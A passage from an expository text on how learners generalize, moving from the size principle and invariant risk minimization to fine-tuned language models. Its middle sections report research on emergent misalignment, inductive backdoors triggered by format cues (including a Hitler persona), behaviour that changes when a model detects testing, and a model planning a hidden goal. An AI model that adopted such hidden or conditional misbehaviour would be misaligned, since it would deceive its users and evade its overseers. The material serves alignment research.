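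After one Dalmatian, adults tended to extend the name to other dogs, with some uncertainty. After three Dalmatians, they mostly kept it to Dalmatians, and after three dogs of different breeds they extended it to dogs in general. Children aged three and four showed a similar but less sharp pattern. The size principle explains why two more Dalmatians should matter even though they rule out none of the meanings that fit the first. If one dog in 20 were a Dalmatian, one example would favour the narrow meaning by 20 to 1 and three would favour it by 8,000 to 1. A learner who initially preferred "dog" by 100 to 1 would still prefer it after one Dalmatian but would favour "Dalmatian" after three.

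Spencer, Perone and colleagues questioned this explanation. In their three experiments, people narrowed the meaning when they saw the examples all at once, but not when they saw them one after another, even with six examples. The formula gives the same answer either way, so Spencer and colleagues attributed the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank later ran 12 experiments with 600 people and traced the disagreement mainly to the order of the trials, not to the timing of the examples.

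How examples are sampled also affects people's judgements, as the theory predicts. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the concept than when they came from elsewhere or he left their origin open. But people did not follow it consistently, so the principle describes an ideal learner better than it describes people.

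### A link that changes between sources

Keeping data from different sources apart gives another clue about which features to trust. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so the network can do well by judging the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photos come from two countries, each called an *environment*, and pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Green looks like a good sign of a cow when the photos are pooled, but comparing the environments shows that the strength of this sign varies, which is a reason not to rely on it in a third country.

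This evidence is also undercutting, because it casts doubt on whether the correlation will continue but not on whether it exists in the photos. The common practice of shuffling all the examples together destroys this evidence.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a way to represent the inputs such that one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. In its practical version, training minimizes

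Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole predictor, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies its outputs. If making the predictions slightly more or less confident would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty. The setting λ determines the penalty's weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A rule based on the digit's shape is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment, while a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test.

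On the pooled data, the best colour rule gives 85% probability to the label that the colour suggests. That is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the rule incurs a penalty in both. A shape rule that gives 75% incurs none. The colour rule's loss is lower by about 0.28 in total, and its squared slopes add up to about 0.015, so the shape rule has the lower sum of loss and penalty once λ is above about 19.

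| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came within about six points of the network that could not see colour at all, although nobody told it which feature to distrust.

Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariance with causation by arguing that a predictor stays optimal under every permitted intervention only if it relies on the direct causes of what it predicts. Suppose X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the random variation in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, but if a rule uses both features, the best weight for X₂ changes from 0.91 to 0.95. If someone later sets X₂ to a million by hand, the two-feature rule's prediction is off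 by more than 900,000, while the rule that uses only X₁ is unaffected.

### How many environments it takes

A feature's link to the label can be stable in every training environment and still change later. The top-left pixel is an extreme case. If it is red in every training environment, the animal rule and the XOR rule are equally invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

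*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a subtler problem, caused by combinations of features. Suppose the colour of the ground and the colour of the sky both differ between cow photos and camel photos. In one country the ground differs by 1 unit and the sky by 3, and in another the ground differs by 3 and the sky by 1. Each feature's link to the label changes, but the sum of the two features differs by 4 units in both countries. If the random variation is also the same, a rule based on the sum passes the invariance test. But the rule does worse than chance in a country where both differences are reversed.

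A third training environment with differences of 2 and 5 would expose this rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM's solution uses only the stable ones if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the best solution by IRM's own standard relies on unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment. The coloured digits had one unstable feature and two environments. Ordinary photos have far more unstable features, and few datasets have that many environments.

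Their result for nonlinear predictors is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on inputs like those in training and uses them everywhere else. The fraction of training inputs on which it differs from the ideal invariant predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features. With 1,000 such features, that fraction can be below one in 10^54, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference. The predictor's penalty is close to zero, but it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs in a sufficiently different environment where the link between the unstable features and the label is reversed.

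The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. Still, its existence means that a low penalty guarantees nothing about distant environments. The guarantee would hold if the training environments covered all the possibilities, but Rosenfeld and colleagues would then expect ordinary training to do just as well.

### IRM in 2026

Seven years after the coloured-digits experiment, IRM works in experiments that suit it, but it has not replaced ordinary training. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created a shortcut in each kind of text in three ways: by inserting words that depended on the label, by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted words, and by keeping more of the texts in which some existing feature matched the label. The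 shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed direction in the test.

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It did worse on texts like those in training, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it discarded a feature that was still useful there. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments identical, the advantage disappeared, as expected if the variation between them provides the evidence. Even a small difference between the environments often started to shift the classifier away from the shortcut.

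They also tried less artificial shortcuts. In one task, the classifier read a short biography and had to decide which of two professions the person had. The person's gender matched the profession's typical gender 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the test reversed this pattern, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%.

The gain was much smaller when the shortcut was an actor's name in a film review. Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. A moderate penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the drop to 4.9 points, partly because opposite effects in the two classes cancelled out, but overall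 accuracy fell to 70.4%.

In all these tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments so that it varied across them. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies of IRM on language found little benefit when the environments were ready-made categories, such as genres of text, and clearer benefits when they were designed around a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. A network with all its weights trained would have more ways to satisfy the penalty without generalizing.

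David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, now accepts that the evidence that it is better than ordinary training "was limited". In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he blames this partly on difficult optimization and partly on labels, which reveal little about how a classifier reached its answer. He still considers invariance a better guide to truth than probability. A false statement can become probable if one source repeats it a million times, but it is less likely to recur across independent sources.

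Lopez-Paz suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and keeping only what the answers share. He reports no experiments on this proposal. He acknowledges that its main weakness is that one model's perspectives are not independent sources, so comparing their answers cannot reveal an error that runs through all its training data. There is also no general method for choosing environments, for either classifiers or language models.

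### Learning from other tasks which features matter

Earlier tasks can change what a learner should conclude from the examples in a new one. Suppose you draw marbles from many bags and find that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, but the colour differs from bag to bag. If the first marble from a new bag is green, you will expect the rest to be green, even if you have never seen a green marble. Goodman called a generalization like "each bag has a uniform colour" an *overhypothesis*, because it is a rule about which rules to expect.

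In 2007 Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed how a Bayesian learner could acquire an overhypothesis from data. In their model, a number α describes how mixed the bags tend to be, and β_c is how common colour c is across all bags. After one marble of colour c from a new bag, the probability that the next one matches it is

(1 + αβ_c)/(1 + α).

The learner estimates α from the earlier bags. If ten colours are equally common, the probability that a second marble from the new bag matches the first is 99.6% when α is 0.005, but only 61% when α is 0.78. The earlier bags cannot contradict any claim about what the new bag contains, but they determine how much the learner can infer from its first marble. Learning from past problems also needs a bias, which here is the assumption that the new bag resembles the earlier ones.

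Children seem to learn something similar about shape. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories whose members shared a shape. When they then heard a name for a new object, they preferred to apply it to other objects of the same shape, so training on some words had taught them which feature to use for others.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small Transformers learn such a rule from text. The sentences used invented words, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" was a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Each of 32 kinds of object kept its shape, while its colour and texture varied. Kemp and colleagues' model inferred an α of 0.005 from these texts, so they did contain evidence for the overhypothesis. Across 120 training runs, including runs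 on altered texts for comparison, the networks always preferred the right shape for nouns they had trained on. For new nouns, their accuracy on the main texts was 51–52%, against 50% for guessing.

Cacioli concludes that the networks memorized the examples without learning the overhypothesis, but the main test cannot show this. The networks had to choose which of two shapes belonged to a noun they had never seen, with no clue to the answer. A learner who knew that every kind has a fixed shape would also have had to guess, just as someone who knows that each bag holds marbles of one colour can't tell the colour in a new bag before drawing one.

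A smaller test is more informative because it first gave the networks one example of a new noun. Seeing "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" improved the average rank of the correct shape, "sallo", from 5.65 to 4.28 among the networks' predictions for "zull". But it also moved "sallo" to 4.33 when the question was about a different new noun. The networks became more likely to repeat a recent word, whichever noun the question was about.

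Even here, the networks may have failed because they could not link the example to "zull" in particular, whether or not they had learned that shape matters. They had never adjusted their internal codes for the new nouns, so they processed all of them almost identically. When Cacioli replaced those codes with the codes of familiar nouns, the networks could tell the words apart.

The networks were also tiny, with at most 25.6 million parameters, and the sentences followed a few fixed patterns, so the result is little evidence about large language models. The networks could do well in training by memorizing 32 shapes, so training did little to favor a more general rule. Cacioli contrasts this with a 2023 experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a Transformer on a long series of small, made-up languages. The words had new meanings in each language, so memorizing the previous meanings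 did not help, and the network acquired several human-like preferences about what new words mean.

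## Fine-tuned language models and the defaults they bring from pretraining

Cacioli's tiny networks were trained only on sentences about invented objects. A large language model brings much more to a new task, because in pretraining it learns to predict text from much of the web, written by many kinds of people, including doctors, liars, novelists and Victorian naturalists. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples to give it a particular skill or manner.

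The fine-tuning examples leave the same sort of question open as the red-pixel photos. Suppose every example shows an assistant giving bad medical advice. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice when the question is medical", and a broad one, "be the kind of speaker who gives bad advice". The two rules give the same result on every training example but different results on a question about tax. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features would choose the broad rule, because that rule doesn't depend on the topic.

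Pretraining also affects which generalization a model learns. If the model can already imitate a malicious speaker, a small change to its weights may be enough to make it talk like one all the time, while making it do so on only one topic may take a larger change.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests. In each example, the assistant's code contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code were misaligned. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

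Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. This second comparison changes only the requests, so the insecure code alone does not explain the broad misalignment.

Even harmless training examples can make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Surprisingly, the model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

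Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a better-behaved solution, but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The starting model therefore strongly influences the outcome, as one would expect if pretraining supplies the prior.

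The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and describes the reason for the broad generalization as an open question. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small details of the training data matter a great deal. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

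### Old bird names and ninety harmless facts

Models can also pick up broad rules other than misalignment. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds by the names that John James Audubon used in the nineteenth century. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in that century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. The narrower rule "use old names for birds" would have fitted the training data just as well. But the result depends on the starting model. Clarke and colleagues note in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the same training had a much weaker effect on an open-weight model and no significant effect on the small model Qwen3-8B.

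A second experiment used 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless and true of many other people. But if each of ten independent facts fits one person in ten, all ten fit only one person in ten billion. Each question also asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the training set included 3,000 ordinary examples without that format.

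The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still called itself ChatGPT in normal use. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on this dataset. When asked for their name in the unusual format, the models replied "Hitler" 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the open-ended questions in that format were misaligned. The 3,000 ordinary examples had ruled out "always be Hitler" but were still consistent with "be Hitler when the format appears".

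### Accounting for the behaviour in the prompt

The comparison with the security class suggests a way to steer generalization without changing the answers in the training data. Tan and colleagues, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues in *Inoculation Prompting*, both published this method in October 2025 under the name *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains on the original answers, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

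Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant would write insecure code in response to 90% of ordinary requests, and a helpful one in response to 1%. Each insecure answer favours malice by 90 to 1, and two answers favour it by 8,100 to 1. An explicit request for insecure code is an undercutting defeater, like the red lamp shining on the vase. If both kinds of assistant would comply with it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many examples there are.

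Training does not literally carry out this calculation. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to assign the answers a higher probability, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They also tested insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented almost all of the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

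The instruction has to describe the behaviour. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often has subtle errors reduced the misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob." That prompt then inoculated the model against Spanish, because the model already expected Bob to speak it. Using "Alice", whom the model expected to write in capitals, worked less well.

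Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation to the kind of shortcut that earlier researchers studied in image classifiers. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test data, this link was reversed. Adding an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience, only during training, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named the wrong concept did much worse. Inoculation does not need the several environments that invariant risk minimization uses to expose a shortcut, but someone must already be able to describe the shortcut.

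A developer can test candidate instructions before training. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best drew out the bad behaviour in the original model also tended to inoculate best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction drew out the behaviour, so the test could not rank them. Small changes in wording can also make a large difference. To stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

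### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation, and the simpler remedy of mixing in good examples, can make a model look aligned in ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated those tests with small cues resembling the training data. For example, they asked models trained on insecure code to format their answers as Python strings.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
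|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Even when only 10% of the data was ordinary chat, the models' answers to plain questions showed almost no misalignment. The models still misbehaved in a broad range of ways, but in fewer situations, so they had not learned just the narrow rule "write insecure code". The ordinary chats contradict "always be malicious" but fit "be malicious when the request looks like a coding task". Clarke and colleagues found in small models that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned data can even strengthen a hidden conditional behaviour.

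Less misalignment remained when training on good examples came after training on bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats. The model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the reminder, about ten times the rate without the reminder.

Inoculation made the behavior depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With it, the rate was nearly 100%, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves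 Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

A second instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, worked much better. It suppressed the name in every run, and the name came back only with very similar instructions. General misalignment changed less than the name did, falling from 11% to 6% with the first instruction and rising to 13% when that instruction returned.

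These experiments mostly used training answers from another source, whereas Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, which learn from their own answers. To get closer to that setting, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When they gave the model that instruction again, 21.6% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite instructions. Inoculation therefore seems worth using, but a model that gives no misaligned answers to standard questions may still have the behaviour.

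### The persona selection account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why training a language model to write insecure code can also lead it to praise Nazis. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting a text requires modeling the people in it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers the user. To predict what a training example will teach, one should therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses Audubon's bird names is more likely than most to be writing in the nineteenth century.

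The account explains inoculation in the same way, since complying with a request for bad code isn't evidence of malice. It also covers cases where the training data describe a behaviour but contain no examples of it. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German. If the model has a picture of each character, a description can change that picture just as an example can.

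Some of the best evidence comes from models' internal activity. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in emergently misaligned versions. Artificially increasing it made the model behave worse, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something learned in pretraining rather than creating something new. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may notice them more often.

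A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are untrained rather than malicious. If fine-tuning on such code had left the language model harmless, the account's defenders could have said that it had correctly inferred that the programmer was well-meaning but careless. The commenter asked for predictions made in advance.

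One of the authors replied that the code in the training set does not look careless. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user of a computer full access to a file, though nobody asked for that. The author added that the account predicts only a rise in malice compared with the original model, which is what happened. The commenter did not accept the first point but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

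Repetition also weakens the objection about base rates. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, but careless ones leave a security hole in 30% of such tasks and malicious ones in 90%. Ten insecure answers in a row multiply the odds of malice by 3^10, or about 59,000, which makes malice about 59 times as likely as carelessness. But the rule "be malicious only in code" fits those ten answers equally well, so the persona account also depends on a consistent character being easier for the model to adopt than one who changes with the subject. The experiments with cues show that models can learn the second kind too.

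Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as only Bayesian updating over characters, and they leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything a model does. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user tossed a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model behind it typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the model's predictions even when it was continuing the user's text.

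### How well anyone can predict the spread

If the persona account were complete, someone who understood human character could predict the side effects of fine-tuning. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation, and fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time. They then measured how much all the other traits changed, which they call *spillover*, and compared several methods for predicting it. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a method ranked the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking had no correlation with the actual order.

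| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt that tells the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The model's average change after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

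The best method predicts one model's changes by carrying out the same training on other models, so it saves little work and does not explain them. The method in the third row ignores which trait the examples showed, yet it does as well as prompting the model for that trait, which is hard to explain under the persona account. Much of the spillover is a general drift that many kinds of fine-tuning cause. In Qwen3.5-9B, the only model for which this comparison is reported, the drift was back towards the version that had only been pretrained. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of the character that developers had added, whatever kind of speaker the new examples portray.

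Some side effects also go against ordinary ideas of character. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. The training method also mattered, as spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from imitating examples of the same trait. Hunter and colleagues call the persona account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. They ran each combination only once, and the sample answers may have shown traits besides the intended one, so some of the apparent spillover could come from the data.

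A narrower forecast works better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, published in November, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. Let p be the rate on the training topic and q the rate on the new one. They found that

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, for example, rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the training topic go with about 10%, 31% and 61% on the new one.

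For each pair of topics, nearly the same line fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. But researchers have to measure the line for each pair of topics first, so they cannot use it to find a side effect nobody has thought to look for.

The usual ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights, reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, so they moved models along the line without changing its slope much. Updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe answers than updating the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. Sycophancy spread to new topics almost completely whichever layers changed. Nobody yet knows why the choice of layers matters for unsafe answers but not for sycophancy.

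Forecasting how a model will generalize is even harder if its prior keeps changing during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues examined versions of the same models saved at different points in pretraining. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. Scores on common benchmarks stayed steady over the same period.

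Wen and colleagues found similar swings without fine-tuning. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model about a hundred facts from Hitler's life in its prompt. After pretraining on two trillion words and word pieces, the model could name him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him, such as the name of his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. A model can apparently identify a character without reliably drawing on the rest of what it has learned about that character. The researchers suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for capacity in the network, and that the most recent training text influences which one prevails. Larger models were steadier on the easier tests but not on harder ones.

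### Honest, or honest when tested

In his talk on alignment, Aaronson argued that the whole problem can be seen as one of out-of-distribution generalization. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and honest. It may mean this and go on acting that way, or it may recognize the test and say whatever the testers want to hear. Both possibilities remain open because the same training record can perfectly fit both "be honest" and "be honest when tested".

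The test corresponds to the red pixel here, because it is present in every example. To separate the possible generalizations, developers would need a situation that the model takes for real use but that they can still check. Such situations get harder to build as models get better at spotting tests.

A preference for rules that use fewer features favours "be honest", which applies whether or not anyone is testing the model. But models can learn rules that depend on whether they are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a model was trained on documents saying that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model began to add the notes when it could infer that it was being evaluated.

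Models also learn from pretraining about characters who hide their aims. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of a rogue AI in stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded that goal. They favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, and cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant. Adding such stories changes the prior, but researchers can't tell from this which of the two rules a particular model has learned.

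Developers call a rule correct if it matches the designer's intention. They can't mean that it agrees with the procedure that scores the training answers, because both rules get perfect scores. They want a model that is honest when nobody is checking, which is the one case where they have no labels.

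## When a learner should hold back an answer

Every learner discussed so far had to give some answer for a cat with a yellow pixel. A learner that may also answer "I don't know" doesn't have to choose between the animal rule and the XOR rule. It answers when all the hypotheses that fit its data agree, and otherwise abstains.

### Answering only where the consistent hypotheses agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this task. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses that includes the true rule. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct label. A single wrong answer fails the run, and the number of "don't knows" must stay below a fixed limit.

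If H is finite and the labels contain no mistakes, the learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that fit every label so far. When they all give the same answer for a new input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and uses the label it receives to delete the hypotheses that were wrong. Each "I don't know" leads to at least one deletion, so the learner can give this output at most |H| − 1 times.

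Suppose H contains only the animal rule and the XOR rule. The learner answers on every red-pixel photo, because the two rules agree there. On the first yellow-pixel photo it outputs "I don't know", and the label it then receives eliminates one rule. After that it can answer on every photo.

Li and colleagues wanted such learners for problems where a learner's choices determine what data it sees. In their example, a traveller must find the cheapest route through a network. Three numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The traveller doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. On the first trip, the traveller learns that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations, and they make the route just taken look cheapest, at 13. A traveller who adopts them will keep taking that route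 and never find the one that costs 12.

A traveller who keeps track of which costs the data determine does better. The cost of (0, 1, 1) must be 3 − 1 = 2 for any weights that fit the data, so the traveller knows it without having used such a road. The data don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the traveller has a reason to try a route that includes a road of that kind. In general, if there is no noise, a learner with d unknown weights needs to say "I don't know" at most d times.

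El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that receives all its labels in advance. They measure its *coverage*, the probability that it answers, and its *risk*, the error rate on the inputs it does answer. The learner again answers only where all hypotheses consistent with the training data agree, so its risk is zero if the true rule is one of those hypotheses.

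No strategy that guarantees zero risk can answer more often than one that answers exactly when all consistent hypotheses agree. If a learner answers an input on which two consistent hypotheses disagree, at least one of them contradicts its answer, and that one may be the true rule.

For a finite set of hypotheses F and m random training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

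coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) · ( (ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ) ),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the learner answers at least 99.2% of the time. But coverage here refers to inputs from the training distribution. A learner can have 100% coverage in this sense and still abstain on every yellow-pixel photo.

Guaranteeing zero risk also takes more data than ordinary learning does. The number of examples grows with |F| itself instead of its logarithm, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this is nearly the best possible. If F is infinite, there may be no guarantee at all. Suppose the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the hypotheses are all the straight lines that could separate two classes. The consistent lines agree only inside polygons whose corners are training points. Apart from those points, each arc lies outside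 its polygon, so the learner abstains on practically every new input, however many examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain useful coverage for more favorable distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

### Caution also needs a default

If H contains every possible function, the consistent hypotheses split evenly on each unseen input, as the earlier counting argument showed. The learner then has to abstain on everything outside its training set, including new photos with red pixels, so it is just a lookup table. Li and colleagues list this as their simplest algorithm. It says "don't know" at most |X| times, once for every possible input.

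A learner that abstains therefore still has to rule some hypotheses out in advance, and its answers depend on which ones. With photos reduced to the animal and the pixel colour, three choices of H give these results after one red-pixel cat and one red-pixel dog:

| Allowed hypotheses | Number allowed | Number still consistent | Response to a cat with a yellow pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that use at most one feature | 6 | 1 | "cat" |
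| The animal rule and the XOR rule | 2 | 2 | "I don't know" |
| All rules | 16 | 4 | "I don't know" |

The learner in the top row ignores the pixel by default and answers "cat" without reservation. If the pixel is a flag that swaps the labels, that answer is wrong, and the zero-risk guarantee doesn't apply because H does not contain the true rule.

Allowing more hypotheses protects against this but reduces coverage. In a photo with thousands of pixels, a learner that allows every 2-sparse rule must abstain whenever any pixel takes a value it never took with that animal in training. This is because a rule that makes an exception for that combination of animal and pixel value still fits all the data.

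### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Unlabelled test inputs can show which disagreements matter in practice. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, present an algorithm called Rejectron that uses them:

- Choose a hypothesis h that fits the training data.
- Look for another hypothesis that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
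- Reject every input on which the two disagree.
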